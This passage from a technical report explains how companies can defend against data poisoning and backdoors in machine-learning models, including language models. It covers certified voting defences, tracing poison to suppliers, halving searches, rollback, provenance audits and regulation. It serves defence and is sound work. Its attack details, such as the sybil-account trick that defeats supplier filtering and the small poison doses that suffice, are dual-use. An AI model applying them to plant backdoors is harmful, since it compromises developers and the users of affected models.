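All these experiments involve attackers who want to lower the model's accuracy. A backdoor does not lower accuracy, so removing the supplier who planted it does not measurably improve it. An attacker can also send a lot of good data along with the poison, in which case removing the supplier makes the model worse. But each simulated device sent either only honest data or only poison.

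Measuring accuracy on each class separately can catch some targeted attacks, such as Dahme's false truck labels. To catch a backdoor, the company would have to measure how often the trigger works, which it can't do without knowing the trigger. Source-by-source testing is therefore a weak way to screen for backdoors before release, but a good way to investigate one that somebody has already found.

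### What a company can gain from source labels in theory

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues proved in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020) that source labels can make a fundamental difference. A problem is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if enough data will, with high probability, produce a model as close as desired to the best one of its type.

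In a pooled dataset, an attacker who corrupts a fixed share α of the items can stop the error from falling below a certain limit, however much data is added. Two classic results give this limit for problems with two classes. If the attacker sees all the data before choosing which items to corrupt, no method can reliably get the error below 2α in the worst case. If chance decides which items the attacker can corrupt, the limit is α/(1 − α). At α = 10%, these limits are 20% and about 11%.

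Now suppose that the data comes from *N* suppliers with *m* items each, and that the attacker controls a share α of the suppliers instead. The attacker may replace their data with anything and knows both the honest data and the training method. As long as α is below one half, there is a method whose extra error, compared with the best model, is at most about

1/√(*k* × *m*) + α/√*m*

where *k* is the number of honest suppliers. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows how the error shrinks rather than its exact size. For ten suppliers, one of them corrupt, it gives:

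| Items per supplier | Extra error, up to constants | Pooled data, 10% corrupt: lowest guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3% | 11% or 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.43% | 11% or 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.043% | 11% or 20% |

The method measures the distance between every pair of suppliers' datasets, defined as the largest difference in error that any model of the chosen type would show between the two. It keeps a supplier if its dataset is close to at least half of the others, and trains on the data from the suppliers it keeps. Most suppliers are honest, so any supplier close to half of the others must be close to an honest one, and its data can do little damage.

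The gain depends on knowing which supplier sent what, as well as on confining the attacker to a few suppliers. Konstantinov and colleagues show this by considering a company that merges all the data and keeps no record of who sent it. Against the same confined attacker, the company can face an error above α/(8(1 − α)), or about 1.4% at α = 10%, with a probability of more than 1 in 20, however much data it has.

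The proof depends on assumptions that real suppliers often break.

| Assumption | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| Fewer than half the suppliers are corrupt | One attacker opens many accounts |
| Honest suppliers' data follows the same distribution | Hospitals treat different patients, or annotators work on different topics |
| Each supplier provides plenty of data | Annotators complete 50 items each |
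| The labels name the true source | A supplier resells somebody else's data, or an attacker uses a stolen account |
| The company can calculate the distances | The model is a large neural network, for which nobody can search all possible versions |

An attacker can do the most damage by opening extra accounts. If an attacker opens 21 accounts alongside 20 honest suppliers, each fake account is close to 20 of the 40 others and passes. Each honest supplier is close to only 19 and fails, so the company discards all the honest data. The company should therefore count suppliers by something hard to duplicate, such as a verified identity or a company with its own bank account.

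Honest suppliers' data can also differ, and data from a hospital that treats mostly children may look as unusual as an attacker's. Konstantinov and colleagues cite work by Qiao showing that when honest sources have different inputs, a robust method can learn a separate model for each source but not a single shared one. They also show that the error can remain above α/(8*m*) however many suppliers there are, so lowering this limit requires more data from each supplier.

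The guarantee also concerns average error on ordinary inputs, so a model can meet it and still contain a backdoor.

### Training separate models and taking a vote

A vote among separately trained models gives a guarantee that covers backdoors. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into *k* parts and trains one model on each. Every model then classifies the input, and the class with the most votes wins. A fixed rule assigns each item to a part based only on the item itself, so adding or removing one item affects only one part and therefore at most one vote.

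One changed vote can reduce the winner's lead by two. The result is safe against

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

added or removed items, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. Suppose 35 of 50 models read a sign as "stop", 14 as "speed limit" and one as something else. The lead is 21, so no ten poisoned items could have changed the answer. Altering an existing item counts as two changes, because the attacker removes one item and adds another. The guarantee applies to each input separately, including inputs that contain a trigger, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out.

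The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The fourth column is the number of added or removed images the vote could withstand and still classify half of the test images correctly.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Changes withstood | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
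| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |

The guarantee can never exceed *k*/2, so strong protection requires many models, but each model then has less data and is less accurate. The drop in accuracy hardly matters on easy digits, but on photographs the company loses a great deal of accuracy to gain protection against nine images.

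The results are much better when only the labels are in doubt, as when an organisation takes its own photographs and pays a vendor to label them. Every model can then learn general features from all the pictures, unlabelled, and only the labels need to be divided among the models. When Levine and Feizi used 1,000 models on the same small photographs, the models' vote withstood 392 false labels and was 89.0% accurate.

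Later work has refined the method without removing this trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each part of the data to train several models, which strengthens the guarantee. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) presents a conjecture that, if true, means voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models need as little data as possible to learn.

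Levine and Feizi divide the data by item. A company with source labels could instead put everything from one supplier into the same part. By the same reasoning, the guarantee would then cover a number of dishonest suppliers rather than a number of poisoned items. A lead of 21 votes would be safe against ten dishonest suppliers, however many items each one poisoned.

Suppose a company with 1,000 suppliers trains 50 models, and one supplier sends 250 poisoned items. If the company divides the data by item, each model receives about five poisoned items. That may be too few to create a backdoor, but 250 is far more than the guarantee covers. If the company divides the data by supplier, one model receives all 250 and may well learn the backdoor, but it has only one vote. Each model also learns from only 20 suppliers, so the models may disagree more and the winning answer may lead by fewer votes.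 An attacker with 25 supplier accounts could still poison the data of up to 25 models.

For large language models, the method is too expensive to be a general defence. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 15 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 750 billion parameters. Split into 50 parts, the same text is enough to train 50 models with 15 billion parameters each, and the company must run all of them to answer each question. Free-form answers are also hard to vote on, because 50 models may write 50 different correct answers. Voting suits small classifiers and narrow decisions, such as whether an agent may run a command.

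### When somebody finds a bad model

An investigation starts with an input on which the model misbehaves. The company should take the model out of use, or at least block the known trigger, and stop other training runs from using the suspect data. It should quarantine the data rather than delete it, because investigators need it for tests and may need it as evidence against the supplier.

Investigators should also consider that a suspected backdoor may not come from poisoned data. The US research programme described by Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural Trojans", weaknesses that work like backdoors but come from shortcuts learned from unpoisoned data. For example, a model may rely on grass to recognise cows because most pictures of cows show them in fields. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut without poisoning the data.

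If poison still seems likely, investigators can try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training items. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) group training items by their effect on the model's parameters. They use a quick approximation of retraining to make the model "unlearn" one group at a time. If the misbehaviour remains, they rule that group out. They repeat this until only the items responsible are left.

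Shan and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of attack against image and malware classifiers, three of which used correctly labelled poison. At least 98.4% of the items it identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poison. At those rates, it would find about 242 of 250 poisoned items and wrongly flag about four clean ones. The eight or so it missed might be too few to restore a backdoor, but investigators with source labels can look up who sent the 242 and remove the other eight too. The method also withstood four attempts to defeat it, though the researchers designed these themselves.

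In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without handing over their data, so a participant is the likely source of any poisoning. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) trace one misclassified input back to the participants who caused the error. They report accurate results on five datasets, including against attackers who adapted to the method.

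### Tracing poison in language models

Results for language models are less consistent. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test in which 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger "TY" and an answer with altered sentiment. A method based on the model's internal representations identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Methods that compare gradients, the adjustments each example would make to the model, did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar.

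*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) shows that success in finding poisoned examples depends heavily on which kind of influence investigators measure. The experiments used AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random poisoned example above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one backdoor test, the same gradient method scored 0.45 when it measured influence on the whole response and 0.73 when it measured influence on the margin between possible answers. A method that compared internal representations averaged 0.58, but its scores varied widely between training runs.

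Speed is no longer the main obstacle. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, processed all 939,343 examples of a fine-tuning dataset in about an hour on eight H100 processors by calculating gradients only for the last four blocks of the network. They tested the method on models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, looking for the training examples whose gradients most resembled those of the harmful answers. The method distinguished insecure code from secure code with an AUC of 0.865 in a Mistral model but only 0.604 in a Qwen model.

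Even 0.865 is a weak signal when poisoned examples are rare. Suppose 250 of the 939,343 examples are poisoned, and the scores of clean and poisoned examples follow two bell curves of equal width. The highest-scoring 20%, nearly 188,000 examples, would contain about 190 of the poisoned ones.

Source labels can make this signal much more useful because investigators can average the scores for each supplier, which tends to cancel out errors. Suppose 1,000 suppliers contributed about 940 examples each, and one of them sent all 250 poisoned ones. That supplier's average would be nearly 13 standard errors above the others, too far to be chance. If it had sent only 50 poisoned examples, its average would be about 2.5 standard errors above, and around five honest suppliers would score at least as high by chance. Real suppliers also differ in subject and style, which makes the comparison less clear.

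A high score does not prove malice either. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of examples that most resembled unsafe behaviour, which made jailbreak attacks up to 22% less successful, but the removed examples included failed calls to software tools and arithmetic word problems. Investigators should use these scores to decide which suppliers to test first, then check their suspicion of a supplier by retraining without that supplier's data.

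### Finding one culprit among 1,000 suppliers

Investigators who know the trigger can also find the poisoned source by retraining, without a ranking of suspects. If one of a company's 1,000 suppliers planted a backdoor, testing them one by one could take up to 1,000 retrainings. Halving the group of suspects with each retraining takes about ten, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

The investigators first train a model without the data of 500 suppliers and try the trigger. If it no longer works, the culprit is among the 500 they left out; otherwise, it is among the other 500. They then put the cleared suppliers' data back, leave out half of the remaining suspects and train again. Each run roughly halves the number of suspects, so at most ten runs narrow the 1,000 suppliers to one. Most of the runs use nearly all the data, so together they take about as much computation as nine full trainings.

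The company can also train all ten models at once. It numbers the suppliers from 0 to 999 in binary, which takes ten digits, and assigns one digit to each model. It trains each model without data from the suppliers whose numbers have a 1 in that model's digit. If the trigger stops working in the models assigned the digits worth 512, 64, 32, 2 and 1 but still works in the other five, the poisoned data came from supplier 611, the sum of those values. Each model uses about half the data, so the whole search takes about as much computation as five full trainings and no more time than one.

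Halving can fail for several reasons:

- **Several culprits have each sent enough poison.** With two, removing one leaves the backdoor in place. The ten simultaneous models may then point to an innocent supplier. Investigators who train one model at a time can still find one culprit, provided they never put back a supplier that only the single-culprit assumption has cleared. They then remove that culprit and start again.
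- **Several accounts have each sent too little.** If five accounts sent 50 poisoned items each and the backdoor needs all 250, removing any one of them stops it. The trigger may then fail whichever half the investigators leave out. Testing both halves reveals the problem but doubles the number of runs.
- **The result varies by chance.** Near the minimum dose, the same data may produce a backdoor in one run and not in the next. If each test is right 95% of the time, all ten are right only 60% of the time. Repeating each test three times and taking the majority result raises this to 93%, but takes 30 runs.
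- **The cause is a natural Trojan.** Honest data from nearly every supplier may contain the shortcut, so the misbehaviour will survive every removal.

The company should confirm the result with two more runs, one that leaves out only the culprit and one that includes it again. Leaving out half of the clean data should not distort the tests much, because a backdoor depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

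The cost depends mainly on the model. Raff and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that training an ordinary model costs between $40 and $100,000. The last row below adds an invented figure for a large language model. The totals assume that each run costs the full amount, so halving would cost somewhat less than shown.

| One training run | Halving, 10 runs | Halving with repeats, 30 runs | One by one, 1,000 runs |
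|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $400 | $1,200 | $40,000 |
| $100,000 | $1 million | $3 million | $100 million |
| $50 million | $500 million | $1.5 billion | $50 billion |

The company can afford even to test every supplier separately for the small model, but almost no one can afford ten pretraining runs for the large one. If the poison came in during fine-tuning, the company can start every test from the same pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning. If it came in during pretraining, the company could try the search on a smaller model first, though a smaller model may not learn the backdoor.

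### Rollback and retraining

Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model. The quickest choice is the latest version trained without the culprit's data. The company can identify that version from its manifests. If the culprit's first delivery arrived on 3 April and the company trained models in March and June, it can put the March model back into service the same day, though users lose the June model's improvements. The company should also check for models fine-tuned from the June version or trained on its output, because they may have inherited the backdoor.

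The company can then retrain from scratch without the culprit's data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) proposes a faster repair for classifiers, in which the company corrects the labels on the poisoned items and continues training until the model converges. This teaches the model to ignore the trigger. The equivalent for a language model is the corrective training described earlier, which is possible now that the company knows the trigger.

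Such a repair is useful while the company prepares to fully retrain the model, but it may leave part of the backdoor in place. A company that cannot afford to retrain should not use the repaired model for decisions where a hidden failure would do serious harm.

Retraining from scratch is safer only if the company removes everything the culprit influenced, including labels the culprit approved for other people, changes to the annotation guide and examples that other workers copied. If investigators traced only some of the poisoned items, the company should still remove the supplier's whole contribution unless the data is irreplaceable. Losing 940 good examples out of 939,343 does almost no harm, while 50 missed poisoned examples could be enough to bring the backdoor back.

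## Checking that the records are true

Tracing poison to a supplier works only if the records name the right supplier. Even a complete, signed manifest can list the wrong sources. Whoever recorded a source may have guessed, copied a reseller's description or lied. An auditor can detect false entries only by comparing the records with evidence that neither the company nor its vendor produced.

### The auditor's procedure

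The auditor should sample the data that the model actually trained on, since a sample from the vendor's list would miss anything that somebody added later. The company first hands over a hash of the complete list of training items, and only then does the auditor draw items at random. In that order, the company cannot swap the list or tidy the chosen records beforehand. The auditor then works through four steps:

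1. Follow each item back through every reseller and intermediate copy to its stated source.
2. Get the source's own copy directly from the source and compare the two.
3. Contact the people who supposedly wrote or labelled the items.
4. Reconcile the quantities bought, delivered and trained on.

For the first step, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, offers a good example. To find the true licences of public datasets, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, gathered every licence that anyone had listed for a dataset, then looked for one that the dataset's creators had attached to the data. They did not count a licence on the accompanying code, or a label on a hosting site unless the dataset's creators had put it there. If they found nothing, they recorded the licence as unspecified. An auditor can treat claims about origin the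 same way and accept only those that lead back to the originator.

For the second step, web pages are the hardest case because they change. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this by using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to collect monthly copies of websites' home pages, terms and instructions to crawlers from January 2016 to April 2024. An auditor can likewise look up the archived copies from just before and just after the company collected a page, although the archive has gaps and a missing copy proves nothing. If the two copies match but the company's file contains a paragraph that neither copy has, that paragraph needs an explanation.

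Permissions change too. On the largest sites in three common web datasets, the share of text that at least one AI-related crawler was completely banned from collecting rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in the year to April 2024. In one of the datasets, sites with 25.9% of the text from the largest domains banned OpenAI's crawlers, while sites with only 4.1% banned Meta's. An auditor therefore can't check an entry such as "crawling permitted" unless it includes the date and the crawler's name.

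In the third step, the auditor should choose which contributors to question and, where possible, find their contact details without the project manager's help, because a dishonest manager could supply an accomplice's number. The auditor asks each person to confirm the dates, the task and the pay, then to explain one or two of the answers submitted from their account. Someone who lent their account to a stranger will struggle to explain those answers.

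Contributors, like Mercor's experts, may not know which company used their work, so the auditor has to show them the item itself and ask about the task. Futurism reports that contracts at Mercor often ended without warning. Many former workers won't reply, so the buyer's contract should allow the auditor to contact them for a year or two after they leave. The auditor should separately report the people who don't reply, because invented workers are likely to be among them.

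The fourth step needs only arithmetic. The figures below are invented.

| | Examples |
|---|---|
| On the vendor's invoices | 20,000 |
| In the signed delivery manifests | 20,150 |
| Rejected by reviewers | 450 |
| Expected in training | 19,700 |
| In the training program's log, counting repeats once | 19,860 |
| Unexplained | 160 |

The 150 examples that the vendor delivered but didn't charge for may be replacements for faulty ones. The 160 extra examples in training are more worrying, since some fine-tuning attacks need only 50. They could be rejected examples that somebody restored, or examples from elsewhere. Comparing the hashes in the log with those in the manifests will identify them. The auditor should compare the hashes even when the totals agree, because an attacker can replace examples one for one without changing the totals.

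The auditor should also take some items from the deliveries and look for them in the training data to detect deletions. Finally, the auditor can submit a few harmless files with deliberately false records to see whether the company's intake checks stop them. Staff must know how to remove these files before training starts.

### Signs of trouble

None of the signs below proves that a record is false, but each justifies a larger sample from the same supplier.

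| Sign | Possible innocent reason | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of source entries date from the same minute | Staff imported them in bulk | Whether the company marked them as reconstructions |
| The source page is newer than the recorded collection date | The site moved to a new address | Archived copies of the old address |
| The licence is more generous than the source's own terms | Somebody copied the licence of the code | The original author's statement |
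| One supplier's source fields are blank or all the same | Its software is poor | The worker accounts behind 20 items |
| No worker has ever failed a quality check | The project is small | The raw results, including items with known answers |
| The vendor wants to choose the sample | Some projects are confidential | Whether an outsider can draw it under a secrecy agreement |
| Several workers share a bank account | They are relatives | Whether they approved one another's work |

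### What audits of public datasets have found

The best evidence on how often dataset records are wrong concerns licences. Wrong licences show that facts about a dataset are easily lost or distorted when people copy and repackage it, although a wrong licence doesn't itself make the data poisonous.

Mahari and colleagues traced 1,858 datasets in 44 collections that developers use for fine-tuning. On three sites that host or list datasets, the licence was missing for most of the 1,858.

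| Site | No licence listed | Licence category too permissive |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% |

The two columns overlap because the second includes datasets that had no listed licence but whose creators had restricted their use. Hugging Face listed a licence for 569 of the datasets, and by the researchers' counts 288 of those labels were more permissive than the evidence supported. People often seem to have mistaken the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data. Much of the missing information did exist, since careful tracing reduced the share of datasets with no known licence to about 30%.

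Sources were also hard to establish. Volunteers read about 500 papers to find out where the text came from, and for 7% of the datasets the only source given in the papers was the web. An auditor cannot trace the text any further from that description.

The Initiative later extended the work to speech and video. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) traced 3,916 datasets from 659 organisations to their original sources.

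| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets traced | 3,717 | 95 | 104 |
| No documented licence or intended use | 19% | 14% | 36% |
| Content whose dataset licence conflicts with the source's terms | 79% of tokens | 55% of hours | 65% of hours |

Many of the conflicts in text datasets arise because a commercial model generated the text and the model's owner forbids using its output to build competing products. The records of such text are often vague. The most common generator listed was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", at 15% of the machine-generated datasets. If one version of a model turned out to have a backdoor, nobody could tell from these records which datasets it had generated.

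More recent work suggests that documentation remains poor. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) followed 124,278 chains from a dataset to a model to an application. Among datasets labelled with one of three common permissive licences, 96.5% lacked the full licence text. Even when a dataset had both the text and a copyright notice, only 28% of the models trained on it kept the notice. Of the applications on GitHub, 74% contained both, compared with 2.3% of datasets. Programmers have had decades to develop the habit and the tools, so dataset documentation can probably improve too.

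All these audits cover only data that somebody has disclosed. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), just 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare their training data in the site's metadata. The NSA advises caution before using a model whose developer gives no assurances about its data. That advice applies to at least nine in ten of the models on Hugging Face, since even a list of datasets is much less than an assurance.

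### Certificates and the Delve allegations

Many buyers skip their own audit and accept a certificate. A common one is the SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses a company's controls over matters such as security, availability and privacy. In March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused Delve, a startup that helps companies obtain such reports, of producing fraudulent audit reports and fabricating evidence of controls for hundreds of customers, according to the summary in Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*.

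Delve denies this. DeepDelver had compared reports that apparently leaked from the company and found identical wording about how well one security procedure worked. Delve argued in a 20 March reply, described in Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, that overlap is normal because many customers adopt the same standard controls. It said its templates are starting points that customers must review and finish themselves.

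About two weeks later, the chief executive, Karun Kaushik, blamed a malicious customer who he said had bought the service under false pretences, stolen internal data and started a smear campaign. He also apologised, saying Delve "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard", and offered every customer a free new audit, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*. Y Combinator, which had invested in Delve, parted ways with it.

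The dispute over wording partly depends on which passages match. Shared templates would explain identical descriptions of a policy, because companies can adopt the same policy. They are a weaker explanation for identical findings about whether the policy worked, because an auditor has to test that separately at each company. But an auditor who runs the same test many times and gets the same result may well reuse a sentence. The apology and the free audits don't settle the dispute.

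Buyers can protect themselves without knowing who is right. Mondaq suggests asking which systems the report covers, when testing took place, what has changed since, and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest. It also considers "zero incidents" across dozens of organisations a reason for curiosity. A buyer can also phone the audit firm, using a number from a public register, to confirm that it issued the report.

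Even a sound SOC 2 report would provide little evidence about poisoning. It might show that annotators need a password and that the vendor removes former employees' access, but it would not normally show that the named expert wrote a given answer or that the vendor hashed the answer when the expert submitted it. A data buyer should use the report to decide which controls to test and then test them on real items.

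### How many items to inspect

If a share *p* of the items is bad and the auditor inspects *n* of them at random, the chance that all *n* are good is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad item, the auditor needs to bring that down to 5%:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

| What the auditor is looking for | Share of items | Items to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| False records, 1 in 20 | 5% | 60 |
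| False records, 1 in 100 | 1% | 300 |
| False records, 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 50 poisoned examples among 100,000 | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| 250 poisoned documents among 260 million | 0.0001% | 3.1 million |

Reading 3.1 million documents at half a minute each would take 26,000 hours, or about 13 years for one full-time reader. A reader who recognised only one poisoned document in ten would need to inspect 31 million.

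Sampling works much better for checking supplier records. A vendor that invents sources usually does so for many items, because faking only a handful would save it little money. False records are also easier to recognise, because a checker can see whether the stated source contains the item. If a vendor copied a fifth of its "expert answers" from the web, checking 14 random items would be enough for a 95% chance of catching at least one copied answer.

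The same formula gives an upper limit on the share of false records when an audit finds none. An auditor who inspects 300 records and finds them all true can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the records are false. In a dataset of 260 million documents, up to about 2.6 million could still be false, so a clean sample cannot rule out a small number of poisoned ones. An audit report should state the upper limit, because "no problems found" could describe a sample of 30 records or 30,000.

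Sampling each supplier separately saves little work unless the auditor has reason to suspect particular suppliers. In the earlier example, 1,000 suppliers contributed about 940 examples each, and 250 of one supplier's examples were poisoned. An auditor sampling from the whole pool would need to inspect about 11,300 examples. Inspecting ten from each supplier would work as well, but that is still 10,000 examples. If signs of trouble narrow the list to 50 suppliers, including the culprit, ten from each is enough, or 500 in total.

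The company should sample only for checks that need a person. A program can compare every file with the publisher's hash using little compute, so the company should run that check on the whole dataset.

### How an outsider can check what a model trained on

So far, the auditor has relied on the company to list its training data honestly. A regulator or customer may doubt that list. It is fairly easy to show that a model trained on certain data, but much harder to show that it trained on nothing else.

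*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national data trust that would collect web text and annotators' feedback and license them to commercial developers for a share of the developers' revenue. The trust would have to make the harder check, verifying that developers who signed up used only its data. The proposal is about sharing the profits of AI, but such a trust could also vet sources on everyone's behalf. But an attacker who got poisoned data past the trust would reach every developer it supplied at once.

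*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to check training records, called proof of training data. The developer keeps the training data in the order it was used, the code, and copies of the model saved at regular intervals, and commits to all of them in advance with hashes. The verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and checks that the result is close to the developer's. The two won't be identical, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. Another test needs less computation and relies on a model doing temporarily better on examples it has just seen. If the model doesn't show this improvement on the data declared for an interval, the developer probably used something else.

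Repeating 2% of the training takes about 2% of the original computation, plus storage for the saved copies. This would catch a developer who had replaced much of the data, but it could easily miss a small amount of poison. Suppose an insider slips 250 undeclared documents into one of 1,000 intervals. A verifier who repeats 20 intervals has a 2% chance of picking the right one and would have to repeat 950 for a 95% chance. If the insider spreads the documents out, more intervals contain poison, but each differs so little from the declared training that the verifier may attribute the difference to the hardware. The developer also has to show the verifier its data, code and model, which few commercial developers would do willingly.

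Trusted hardware, as in the Atlas system described earlier, avoids some of this exposure but slows training modestly. The outsider checks the processor's signed hashes of the program, the data and the finished model without seeing the data. The outsider has to trust the chip's maker and trust that the chip can resist attacks by its owner. In 2025 an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors using equipment that cost under $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a dishonest developer would have.

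A data owner can also plant marks without the developer's cooperation. Suppose a publisher writes 1,000 random sentences of the same kind, picks one at random to insert in its archive and keeps the other 999 secret. It then measures how predictable each sentence is to a model. If the model wasn't trained on the inserted sentence, that sentence has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking as the most predictable. If it does rank first, that is strong evidence that the model was trained on the archive or a copy of it.

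One copy of a sentence rarely leaves a measurable trace. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted sequences in the training text of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Sequences of 100 tokens that appeared 1,000 times could be detected with an AUC of 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing, but 100 repetitions were not enough for reliable detection. Developers who remove duplicate text would delete most of the copies. The publisher also needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

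After a poisoning attack, marks could help check a company's claim that it has retrained its model without a certain supplier's data. If the supplier's mark is still detectable in the model, the claim is probably false. A missing mark is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, since the model might never have learned the mark.

| Method | What it can show | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
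| Proof of training data | The declared data produced this model | Saved copies, repeated training, access for the verifier | A few undeclared documents |
| Trusted hardware | A known program trained this model on files with these hashes | Suitable processors and some extra training time | Tampering by the machine's owner, later training elsewhere |
| Planted marks | The model trained on the marked text | Many repetitions and access to the model's probabilities | All unmarked data |

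All three methods pass a model even if its declared data contains poison. They can establish which dataset needs examining, but an auditor still has to check it for poison.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has two sets of rules on training data. The first covers general-purpose models, such as large language models. Since 2 August 2025, anyone who puts a new one on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training content. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission has been able to enforce this rule since August 2026. Under the Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used and the 10% of crawled web domains that supplied the most content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. Developers need to disclose little more than the type of any data they licensed from rights holders.

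This would help a little against poisoning. C4, one of the web datasets that Longpre and colleagues examined, draws on nearly 16 million domains, so a list of its top 10% would have about 1.6 million names. A site with 250 poisoned pages might well be on it, but nothing would distinguish it from the others. If somebody later exposed the site, outsiders could look it up on the list and ask what the developer had done about it. They couldn't do this for poison posted on a large forum, because the list would name only the forum.

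The second set of rules covers high-risk systems, such as those that help select job applicants. Their developers must document where the data came from and how staff collected, labelled and cleaned it. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent and detect data poisoning, which the Act mentions by name. These duties are closer to what a security auditor needs, but they do not apply yet. An amending law moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The documentation will go to regulators and assessors, not the public.

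Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary covers the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected the data, how it cleaned them and whether it used machine-written data. The law lets developers give the number of items as a range. A reader may learn that a developer bought data from vendors and have reason to ask further questions, but cannot trace any single item to its source.

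China has the most detailed rules on source records. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require lawful sources. Under a 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, a developer needs a licence for open data, collection records for data it gathered itself, and a contract with the supplier's assurances for data it bought. The document also requires developers to reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, and to have people check at least 4,000 random items, of which 96% must pass.

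These thresholds are meant for banned content and do almost nothing against a backdoor. If 250 of 260 million documents are poisoned, a sample of 4,000 has a 0.4% chance of including at least one of them. The dataset would still pass with 160 bad items in the sample. The rules on annotation are more useful, because they bar anyone from both labelling and reviewing in the same task. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

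No public disclosure under these laws is detailed enough to find a small amount of poisoned data, and more public detail would help attackers. A full list of crawled domains would show them which expired domains to buy, and collection dates would show them when to act. Regulators could instead have each developer give them its complete signed manifest confidentially and publish only the root hash. When somebody discovers a poisoned site, the regulator could search the manifests, tell the affected developers, and use the published hashes to check whether any developer had changed its manifest since publishing the hash.
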